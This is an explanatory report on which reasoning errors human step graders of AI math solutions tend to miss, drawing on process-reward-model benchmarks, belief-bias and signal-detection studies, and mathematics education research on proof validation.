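# Which reasoning errors human step graders miss most often

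## What a step grader does and how missed errors are counted

A step grader is a person who reads a written solution one step at a time and marks each step as correct or incorrect. AI developers hire step graders mostly for mathematics, where a language model's final answer is often easy to check but its reasoning is not. Developers train models on these marks, called step labels, and researchers use them as an answer key when testing whether a model can find mistakes. An error that the grader misses goes into the data as a correct step.

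Graders probably miss some kinds of errors more often than others. Spotting a wrong multiplication takes different work than noticing that a proof assumes its own conclusion. Psychologists, mathematics educators and AI researchers have each measured parts of this difference, but they studied different readers and counted missed errors in different ways.

### Step labels and process reward models

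A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a school problem about a leaking boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. The model correctly works out that the shore is 80 feet away. It then writes that the boat takes on 0.2 litres per ten feet, gets 1.6 litres for the whole trip, and gives 16 as its final answer. Sixteen is correct, so the solution passes if only the final answer is checked.

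Model-written solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problem is harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest set, drawn from olympiad-level competitions.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, often using human labels for each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many candidate solutions, to steer a search partway through a solution, or as the reward when they train another model by trial and error. Human labels are slow to collect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as high in fidelity but limited in scale, and lists many automated substitutes. One common substitute has a model continue the solution from a given step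 many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures how promising the step is, which is different from whether it is correct.

### Stopping at the first error

In many labelling projects, including the one behind much of PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 step labels, the grader stops at the first wrong step, producing a first-error label. Zheng and colleagues give the usual reason in ProcessBench, which is that the correctness of steps after an error can be ambiguous. If a step yields x = 2 where the true value is 3, and the next five steps do flawless algebra with 2, a grader could defend marking those five steps either correct or incorrect. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had their graders skip the remaining steps to avoid the same ambiguity.

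The training method can do without the later steps as well. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the standard objective. If step j is the first wrong one, training maximises

log P(step j is incorrect) + the sum of log P(step t is correct) over all t < j.

The sum excludes everything after step j. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gets a similar result by labelling the solution up to each step, because an error in the solution up to one step is also in the solution up to every later step.

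Other researchers grade every step, including those after the first error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict olympiad marker would. Under that rule, 780 of their 1,860 steps are wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that recent models often correct their own mistakes. They therefore count a later step as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it fixes the error or makes a sound fresh start.

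The choice of grading method changes what counts as a miss. Suppose a ten-step solution has a slip in step 4 and every later step depends on it. First-error grading records one wrong step and grading as in Hard2Verify records seven, so a grader who passes the slip has missed either one error or seven. If the same grader passes step 4 but objects to step 6, steps 4 and 5 are labeled correct under first-error grading, even though the grader rejected the solution. First-error grading may also never count an error late in a solution, because grading stops at an earlier one. This would hide error types that tend to come near the end, such as a forgotten final case.

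### The error types, in one short solution

The task is to show that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n, and to find the quotient for n = 7. A correct solution follows.

1. n³ − n = n(n² − 1) = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. Either n or n + 1 is even, so 2 divides the product.
3. Dividing n by 3 leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. In these cases 3 divides n, n − 1 or n + 1 respectively, so 3 divides the product.
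4. 2 and 3 have no common factor above 1, so 6 divides the product.
5. For n = 7, n³ − n = 343 − 7 = 336, and 336 ÷ 6 = 56.

An **arithmetic slip** is a wrong calculation in an otherwise sound method, such as line 5 ending in 54. The grader has to recompute the line but doesn't need any other line to do so.

A **sign error** is a plus or minus sign, or the direction of an inequality, wrongly carried from one line to the next. For example, a proof might begin with n³ − n = n(n² + 1). The expression n(n² + 1) looks normal on its own, so the grader must compare the two sides, for instance by multiplying out. With inequalities, the cause can be a false rule instead of careless copying. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) gives the example of concluding a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d. If the two starting inequalities are 0 < 1 and 0 < 5, the conclusion is 0 < −4, which is false.

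A **case error** is a division into cases that leaves one out or treats one wrongly. If remainder 2 were deleted from line 3, the remaining cases would still be handled correctly, so the grader would have to list the remainders independently to notice the omission. The grader also has to know which cases the problem requires, and may otherwise report a missing case that isn't needed. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared short proofs with a fuller published one and reported a missing case. Human experts overturned the verdict because the statement to be proved did not require that case.

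An **omission** is the absence of a needed premise, condition or inferential step. If line 4 is shortened to "2 and 3 divide the product, so 6 does", it no longer gives the reason. A grader who knows the reason may fill it in without noticing. Whether the shortened line counts as an error depends on the grading instructions. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step with incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The shortened line is not a major mistake under that definition. Pandit and colleagues require sufficient justification for every result that a step relies on, so a grader following their instructions could fail the line.

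A **false intermediate lemma** is an untrue claim that later steps rely on. For example, line 4 might claim that if two numbers divide N, then so does their product. This holds for 2 and 3, the numbers used in the solution, so checking those numbers doesn't reveal the error. The grader has to try others, such as 4 and 6, which both divide 12 even though their product, 24, does not.

An **invalid inference** is a step that does not follow from what came before, even if its conclusion is true. If line 3 were "the product has three factors, so 3 divides it", the conclusion would still be true, and a grader who checks only the conclusion would accept the line. A grader can catch the error by trying the same reasoning on another product. For example, 2 × 2 × 2 has three factors but equals 8, which is not divisible by 3.

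A **circular argument** assumes what it sets out to prove. If line 3 were "6 divides n³ − n, so 3 divides it too", the inference would be valid and both halves would be true, so the grader would have to trace the premise back to find that it is the statement under proof. Longer circles are harder to see. Course notes from Stanford describe a writer who uses Euclid's lemma (a prime that divides ab divides a or b) to prove that prime factorisations are unique, and then uses unique factorisation to prove Euclid's lemma. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also counts a proof as circular if its premise is only equivalent to the statement being proved, so the grader may have to recognise the claim in different words.

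Researchers define these error types differently. *ComBench* (2026) counts a theorem-like claim as a "false lemma" even if it merely lacks support. *LeanPRM* (2026) puts missing cases and missing side conditions in one class. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) counts a calculation mistake only if it undermines the conclusion, which excludes many slips. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues told graders to look for mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors but did not ask them to record the type, judging such sorting intractable. Labels without types cannot yield a miss rate for each type. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in solutions themselves, so that they know where each error is and what type it is.

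### Misses, false alarms and the willingness to flag

Imagine a grader who sees 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Flags | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct steps | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong steps that the grader accepts, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the grader flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Although that rate is low, 45 of the grader's 115 flags (39%) are mistaken, because there are nine times as many correct steps as wrong ones.

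Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the grader labels 92.5% of the steps correctly, but someone who accepted every step without reading would score 90%. Pandit and colleagues therefore use separate accuracies for correct steps and wrong steps, which equal 100% minus the false-alarm rate and 100% minus the miss rate, respectively.

A low miss rate may reflect a good eye or just a quick trigger. False alarms can have trivial causes: one of the graders working for Uesato and colleagues failed a solution that the researchers considered correct, because of a blank step before the final answer. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose each step leaves the grader with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion of correct steps follows a bell curve, suspicion of wrong steps follows a second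 bell curve of the same width further up the scale, and the grader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is 100% minus the miss rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the imaginary grader, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.2. A d′ of zero means the grader cannot tell wrong steps from correct ones.

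Now keep d′ fixed and move only the threshold.

| Threshold for flagging | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 56% | 17% |
| As above | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Low | 20% | 9% | 66% |

The miss rate ranges from 9% to 56% even though the graders' ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones stays the same. Readers who see a 56% miss rate without the false-alarm rate can't tell whether the errors were hard to see or the graders were reluctant to object. The equal-width curves are an assumption, and graders' actual suspicion may not follow them, but the trade-off between misses and false alarms doesn't depend on the curves' exact shape.

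Models also differ in how readily they flag steps as wrong. On Yang and colleagues' step-level test, a process reward model trained on PRM800K flagged about 4% of the correct steps and tended to miss wrong ones. Another model, Math-Shepherd, flagged about 62% of the correct steps.

### Why rates from different studies do not line up

The first factor is the mix of correct and wrong steps. If the imaginary grader, with the same 30% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate, moved to a set in which 42% of the steps were wrong, as in Hard2Verify, only about 9% of the flags would be mistaken instead of 39%. The mix may also change how readily graders flag steps, since people who expect errors tend to flag more. Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with wrong final answers for 85% of their sample, to avoid spending expensive human time on correct steps. In their logical-deduction task, 294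 of 300 solutions contained a mistake, leaving only six correct solutions that a grader could wrongly flag as containing one.

Researchers also have to combine the verdicts of several graders. Uesato and colleagues had two people read each solution. Among one model's solutions with correct answers, 7.9% counted as containing an error if both graders had to flag it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

Agreement between graders cannot settle which figure is nearer the truth, because two graders who overlook the same circular argument still agree. The graders in that project agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training solutions, many of which had wrong answers. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a correct-answer solution was sound throughout. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was .915 for the first task but only .34 for the second. Together, 87% agreement and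 a kappa of .34 imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on the second task, since graders accept most correct-answer solutions.

The studies also differ in their graders and problems. Tyen and colleagues used graders with no special knowledge and picked tasks where mistakes would be easy to see, such as sorting words alphabetically. Most of Hard2Verify's graders had advanced degrees in mathematics, and they read olympiad proofs. A higher miss rate among these experts would not show that they were worse graders or that errors in proofs are a harder type to catch, because the studies differ in the difficulty of their problems and in other ways.

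Miss rates for two error types are best compared within one study, where the same graders read both types in solutions of similar difficulty. Even then, researchers usually have to use one false-alarm rate for all error types, because false alarms occur on correct steps, which have no error type. A grader can also flag the right step for the wrong reason. If line 3 omits a case and a grader rejects it for being too terse, the grader is counted as having caught the omission unless the researchers ask what was wrong with the line.

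## Early psychology: arithmetic slips, invalid inferences and circular explanations

Psychologists were asking people to judge sums, syllogisms and explanations long before anyone graded an AI system's solutions. The items were short, often a single line, and most of the participants were students. But the researchers usually planted the errors and mixed in correct items, so some of the studies can measure false alarms as well as misses. In several of these tasks, people seem to judge a line partly by whether its result looks right, which makes an error with a plausible result easier to miss.

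### Wrong answers that look right

In an arithmetic verification task, a person sees an equation such as 4 × 38 = 154 and says whether it is true. Working out the product always works, but people also use quicker methods. They may judge by whether the equation looks familiar, or notice that it breaks a rule. For example, 7 × 3 = 24 must be false because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

Lemaire, a psychologist who has studied these shortcuts since the 1990s, describes experiments with Lynne Reder that compared two kinds of wrong answer. For example, 4 × 38 is 152, so 153 and 154 are both wrong, but only 153 breaks the rule that an even factor makes the product even. A reader who remembers this rule can reject 153 without multiplying, but needs more work to reject 154, even though 154 is further from the correct answer.

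A second shortcut is to check that a multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, which rules out 15 × 4 = 62. In *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?*, Masse and Lemaire found that people rejected false products faster when the answer broke either rule than when it broke neither. People rejected answers that broke both rules no faster than answers that broke only the five rule. Masse and Lemaire concluded that people apply only the most efficient check instead of combining the two.

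Some slips pass both checks. Someone who multiplies 4 by 38 and carries 2 instead of 3 gets 142. A carrying slip changes the product by a multiple of ten, so the last digit stays the same and neither rule is broken. The result is also close to the correct answer, 152, so it is hard to reject by estimation. Since 4 × 40 is 160, 952 is obviously wrong, but 142 looks reasonable.

People may also accept even answers simply because they see more of them. If each factor is as likely to be odd as even, three products in four are even. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition* extended a 1984 study by Krueger and Hallford and found a strong parity effect when both numbers being added were even. A parity rule should work as well for 3 + 5 as for 4 + 6, so familiarity with even numbers may explain this result better, unless people find the rule for two even numbers easier to remember.

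People do not always rely on plausibility. Lemaire and Fayol (1995), in *When plausibility judgments supersede fact retrieval*, studied the conditions that favour judging an answer by its plausibility over recalling it from memory. Much of the evidence also consists of response times, and someone who rejects a wrong answer slowly has still caught it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which slips take more work to catch than of how many a step grader with plenty of time would miss.

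People also use plausibility to check their own work. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982), Allwood and Montgomery had ten people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems, and told another ten to check each substep after finishing it. The solvers detected 25 of 56 errors, a miss rate of 55%. The instructions to check led the second group to remove nine errors. Solvers most often detected an error by noticing that a calculated value was extreme. This would catch a standard deviation of 4,000 for exam marks out of 100, but not one of 14 that should have been 12. Allwood studied the subject again in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (1984).

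About half of the detected errors were computational. Whether this means arithmetic slips are easier to find than other errors depends on how many slips the solvers made. They caught more than 80% of their slips if they made 15, but about 30% if they made 40. Solvers also differ from step graders in that they know what they meant to write, which may help them notice a departure from their plan or may lead them to see what they intended instead of what they wrote.

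### Invalid inferences with believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested how much people judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. Many later studies copied their design.

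One pair of their premises is that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. This inference is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe.

The same premises do not establish that some addictive things are not cigarettes. In a world where cheap cigarettes exist but expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, both premises hold, yet every addictive thing is a cigarette. In the real world the conclusion is true, so a reader who checks only the conclusion will accept an invalid argument. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid, so Evans and colleagues could attach the same conclusion to a valid argument and to an invalid one.

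In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates with no experience of such tasks each judged four arguments, one of each type. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words written like news articles. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments used the same four types. The percentages below are the share of arguments that readers accepted as valid.

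| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 readers) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 readers) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 readers) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Accepting an invalid argument is a miss, and rejecting a valid one is a false alarm. In Experiment 1, the miss rate was 92% for believable conclusions and 8% for unbelievable ones, while the false-alarm rate was 8% for believable conclusions and 54% for unbelievable ones. With only 24 readers, one person's answer changes each figure by about four percentage points, but the later experiments show a weaker version of the same pattern.

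Evans and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. To test whether the passages distracted readers from the premises, they showed one group in Experiment 2 only the premises. That group's answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. In case students had misunderstood the task, the instructions for Experiment 3 told them to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

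In Experiment 2, 48 readers explained aloud their verdicts on a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. This suggests that those who accepted the argument paid more attention to its premises, though some readers may have made up their explanations after deciding. The readers also did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In Experiment 3, everyone judged two arguments of this type, and 9 of the 16 who accepted one also accepted the other, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected it.

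A step grader is in a similar position to these students when a line the grader knows to be true does not follow from the previous ones. The students' task is easier in one respect, because a syllogism contains only one inference, whereas people reading a flawed mathematical proof have to find the bad line first.

### Does belief change ability or willingness?

Evans and colleagues suggested that people may uncritically accept conclusions they agree with but check the logic of those they doubt. If so, readers should be better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. Their percentages seem to fit this prediction. In Experiment 1, they give a d′, the measure of ability introduced earlier, of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones. The values are about 0.7 and 1.4 in Experiment 2, and 0.9 and 1.6 in Experiment 3.

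These calculations pool the answers of different people, which can distort the result. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed the individual answers of 993 people from 22 studies. Participants had rated each argument on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Such ratings provide several thresholds for each person. Counting only the surest "valid" answers gives a strict threshold, and including less sure answers gives a more lenient one. The researchers could then test whether the two bell curves of signal detection theory have the same width, and they found the widths close to equal.

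Ability hardly differed between the two kinds of conclusion. The distance between the curves was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Both values are low, so any threshold produces many misses, many false alarms, or a fair number of both.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, reached a similar conclusion with a different signal-detection model. They found that belief changed people's threshold for accepting an argument, not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A change in threshold can greatly affect miss rates. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, had 76 psychology students judge 64 syllogisms each. If the curves have equal widths, a reader with the students' average ability and thresholds would miss about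 63% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and about 30% of those with unbelievable ones. The same reader would reject about 18% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and about 40% of those with unbelievable ones. Ability differed slightly in this study, at 0.57 for believable and 0.76 for unbelievable conclusions, but most of the gap in miss rates comes from the threshold.

The average may not describe everyone. One of the 22 studies had also given its 182 participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. Trippas and colleagues split the participants by score. The 111 who had solved at least one problem had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The other 71 had a d′ of 0.49 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.55 for believable ones. Better reasoners may therefore examine a conclusion more carefully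 when they doubt it, as Evans and colleagues suggested, while weaker reasoners may gain nothing from doubting.

Difficulty matters too. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. These two results don't overturn the general finding about thresholds, but they make it risky to assume that belief affects only a skilled grader's willingness to object when the solution is hard.

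If belief bias comes mostly from people's willingness to accept arguments, it should shrink in a task where that willingness matters less. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) describes experiments in which people saw two syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one, so a general readiness to accept arguments didn't help them. The first two experiments found no evidence of belief bias, but step graders have no such comparison to rely on.

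### Circular explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Circular arguments are logically valid, since a claim always follows from itself, so they pass the validity test that readers of syllogisms are supposed to apply. Early experiments on circularity used explanations of psychological findings rather than proofs.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. In half of the conditions, the explanation also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to its logic. Participants rated how satisfying each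 explanation was.

People without training in neuroscience preferred the good explanations, so they could detect circularity to some extent. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of circular explanations from below the midpoint of the scale to about the midpoint, while their ratings of good explanations barely changed. Students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience were also more satisfied with circular explanations that mentioned the brain. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when these contained irrelevant neuroscience.

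The added text also made the explanations longer, and longer explanations may seem more thorough. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested length and neuroscience together. People found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience had a separate effect. In a second study, participants compared a good explanation directly with a bad one and usually chose the good one, but they had trouble when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

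Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, replaced the neuroscience with irrelevant information from other fields. Neuroscience increased the appeal of explanations more than social science or the natural sciences did, so neither extra text alone nor the prestige of science in general can account for the effect.

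In that study, adding neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, which looks more like a general rise in approval than a specific failure to notice circularity. In the 2008 experiment, untrained readers gave higher ratings only to the circular explanations, so the irrelevant text narrowed the gap between good and bad. In a grader, the first effect would be a lower threshold for approval, and the second would be a reduced ability to tell good from bad.

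These ratings can't be converted into a miss rate, because someone who finds an explanation mildly satisfying might still mark it as circular if asked to look for circularity, and someone who finds it unsatisfying might be unable to say why. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often people overlook circular reasoning than of irrelevant technical detail making it more acceptable.

### Does hard-to-read type make people more careful?

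If readers accept plausible results too quickly, slowing them down might help. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported a simple way to do this. Forty Princeton students took the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test, half of them in a font that was hard to read. Those students solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 in the other group. Alter and colleagues proposed that readers mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem and therefore think harder.

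*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. About 70% of the participants came from a single online experiment, but an analysis that gave each experiment equal weight also found no effect. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant benefit.

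The original result came entirely from one problem. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people answer 100. In that experiment, 16 of 20 students solved the problem in the hard-to-read font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculated that if the normal-font group had done as well as that sample, the original difference would not have been statistically significant.

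Alter and colleagues later suggested that the hard-to-read font helps only people able enough to benefit from further thought. The pooled data do not support this. Across four experiments at Yale, students averaged 2.16 with the normal font and 2.09 with the hard-to-read one. In two experiments, Meyer and colleagues also told participants afterwards which tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Before this hint, the 2,145 people who ended up with all three problems right had averaged 2.46 with one font and 2.45 with the other. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, whatever the reader's skill with numbers.

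The font slowed people down slightly, from 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that Meyer and colleagues could pool. The extra time may have gone into deciphering the letters. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to Alter and colleagues, distinguishes how easily a problem can be read from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argues that the two affect reasoning differently. The font experiments changed only how easily the problems could be read, so they don't show whether polished wording or a confident tone in AI-written reasoning makes a wrong answer easier to accept.

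Solving a problem is also a different task from judging someone else's argument. Syllogisms are closer to a step grader's work, but the evidence from them is no more encouraging. Alter and colleagues reported a benefit for two syllogisms but excluded four comparable ones, saying that nearly everyone got them right or nearly everyone got them wrong. Meyer and colleagues list five later attempts to replicate the benefit, of which one succeeded. In one of the failures, an experiment with 76 students by Trippas, Handley and Verde, the hard-to-read font made students worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, lowering their score from 0.92 to 0.51. The statistical evidence for this harm is modest, and the font did not detectably change how strongly students' beliefs affected their willingness to accept a conclusion.

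## Readers of flawed proofs, 1989 to 2018

A proof contains more inferences than a syllogism, and the reader has to check both each inference and whether together they prove the stated theorem. Mathematics educators call this proof validation, and since the late 1980s they have studied how schoolteachers, students and research mathematicians do it. Students often accepted an argument that assumed its own conclusion, while none of the mathematicians in two studies did. The mathematicians were more divided over whether to accept a true step given without a reason, because they could supply the reason themselves.

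### Arguments in the usual form

In 1989 Martin and Harel studied trainee elementary school teachers. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that these trainees often judged a proof by its form. They would accept a flawed argument (a miss) if it used the two-column layout traditional in school geometry, with statements on one side and reasons on the other, and reject a valid proof written as a paragraph (a false alarm).

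In a study published in 2002, Knuth interviewed 16 well-qualified high-school teachers and found that many were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

Algebra can have the same effect as a familiar layout. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, cite a study by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected algebraic arguments to earn the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. They also cite later work by Weber with successful undergraduates, which suggests that a mistaken idea of proof is not the main problem for such students. Few of these undergraduates believed that examples could prove a general claim, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments.

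### Four arguments for one theorem

Three research teams gave their readers the same four arguments, so their results are easier to compare than most. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, took the arguments from take-home tests in which students tried to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n.

One of the arguments is valid. Its author notes that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some k. The squares of these numbers are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, so neither is a multiple of 3.

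Another argument is full of errors. Its author splits the problem into odd and even n², which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, uses n for two different numbers in one equation, slips in the algebra, and never properly shows that n is a multiple of 3. A much shorter argument goes from n² = 3x to n · n = 3x and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n, with a gap before that last step. In the last argument, the author supposes that n² is a multiple of 3 and then writes n = 3m, which is what the proof was supposed to establish, so the argument is circular. Selden and Selden describe it as a proof of the converse, because the remaining lines show, apart from a slip in notation, that if n is a multiple of 3 then n² is too.

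Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates who were four or five weeks into their first course on proofs. Weber asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud as they judged the arguments. Inglis and Alcock had 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians read the arguments alone, on a screen with a hidden camera that tracked their eyes. Weber's study and Inglis and Alcock's study also used an argument about prime numbers that relies on a false lemma. The table shows how many readers accepted each argument.

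| Argument | 8 students, final verdict (Selden and Selden) | 18 undergraduates (Inglis and Alcock) | 12 mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) | 8 mathematicians (Weber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Circular | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| False lemma | not used | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid proof | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Inglis and Alcock's undergraduates accepted the circular argument exactly as often as the valid proof. Their miss rate over the four flawed arguments was 44%, and their false-alarm rate on the valid proof was 39%. Mathematicians reading under the same conditions missed 10%, all of them on the gap. Their false-alarm rate was 42%, but it came from a single, awkwardly written proof. One mathematician rejected it because the author had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order. The only one of Weber's mathematicians to reject it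 also objected to the presentation.

The undergraduates did best on the argument with the gap, which 14 of the 18 rejected. This may be because readers judge an argument by whether it makes sense to them, as comments from Selden and Selden's students suggest those students often did. One student correctly rejected the argument with the gap, writing that she did not understand the reasoning, but accepted the circular one, writing that it was the easiest to understand. The algebra in the circular argument is easy to follow, so readers feel they understand it throughout, whereas the conclusion of the other argument seems to come from nowhere.

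Each flaw appeared in only one argument, so the gap may have been easy to see because its argument is five lines long and contains almost nothing else. A gap in the middle of a page of correct algebra might be harder to notice.

### What changed on a second reading

Selden and Selden recorded each student's verdict at the beginning and end of two readings. At first, 15 of the 32 verdicts were right, which the researchers considered about as good as chance. But nine of the 32 were "unsure", and 15 of the other 23 were right. Inglis and Alcock's undergraduates had to give a definite verdict, and they judged the same four arguments correctly in 41 of 72 cases, or 57%. Students may therefore do slightly better than chance.

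By the end of the second reading, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, asked and answered questions throughout and did not accept "unsure" as a final verdict, so rereading alone did not produce this result. Wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, so most of the improvement came from students who had been undecided. Guessing on the nine undecided cases would have added four or five right answers, but the students gained eleven, so something in the interviews helped. A step grader who works alone, however, cannot ask anyone where a line came from.

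Even after spending 15 minutes on the argument full of errors, one student accepted it as a proof with a minor fault in notation. Most of the errors the students found were local. Five of the eight commented on notation such as n² = 9n², and four saw that 3n + 1 is not the way to write an odd number. Only two said that the circular argument proved the converse. They were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves before seeing the arguments.

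Some students reached the correct verdict by noticing a smaller fault. In the last line of the circular argument, the author wrote that m is a multiple of 3 but probably meant n². One student first called the argument a proof, then changed her mind after 30 seconds of silence because the author had shown something about m, not n. She noticed that the argument started in the wrong place only after the interviewer asked where m had come from. Seven of the eight students eventually rejected the argument, but that figure overstates how many noticed that it was circular.

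### A true line that does not follow

In the argument with the gap, the author concludes from n · n = 3x that 3 divides n. The conclusion is true, but the earlier steps don't show why. The same inference fails with 4 in place of 3, since 2 · 2 = 4 · 1 but 4 does not divide 2. It works for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The author mentions neither fact. Trying examples won't reveal the gap, because the conclusion is the theorem itself and has no exceptions.

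In 2005, Alcock and Weber reported how well 13 mathematics majors detected an unsupported step in a proof from real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six students rejected the proof, but Weber notes that only two of them did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The miss rate was therefore 54% if every rejection counts as detecting the error, and 85% if only rejections for legitimate reasons count. The study has no false-alarm rate because the students judged only one proof, which was flawed.

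A short argument about square roots shows how such a step can escape notice. Suppose someone wants to prove that √n grows beyond every bound as n increases, and writes:

1. For every n, n is less than n + 1.
2. So √n is less than √(n + 1), which means that the sequence of square roots always increases.
3. So √n eventually exceeds any given number.

All three lines are true, and the second follows from the first. But the third does not follow from the second, because a sequence can keep increasing without exceeding every bound. For example, 1 − 1/n increases with n but never reaches 1. A correct proof would instead show that √n exceeds any bound B whenever n is larger than B².

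As with the believable syllogisms, a reader who asks only whether each line is true will accept this argument. To find the fault, the reader has to state the rule that would justify the last step (every increasing sequence grows beyond all bounds) and look for an exception. Mathematics educators call such a rule a warrant. Authors often leave out warrants they think the reader can easily infer, so the reader has to notice that a step needs one, work out which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is valid. Alcock and Weber found that most students do not infer and check warrants.

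All eight mathematicians in Weber's study saw that the fact about primes would fill the gap in the argument about multiples of 3, but they struggled to decide whether the student was entitled to leave it out. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said the answer depended on what the class had already proved. One of the five reasoned that the students probably didn't know the fact, because the exercise would be silly if they did.

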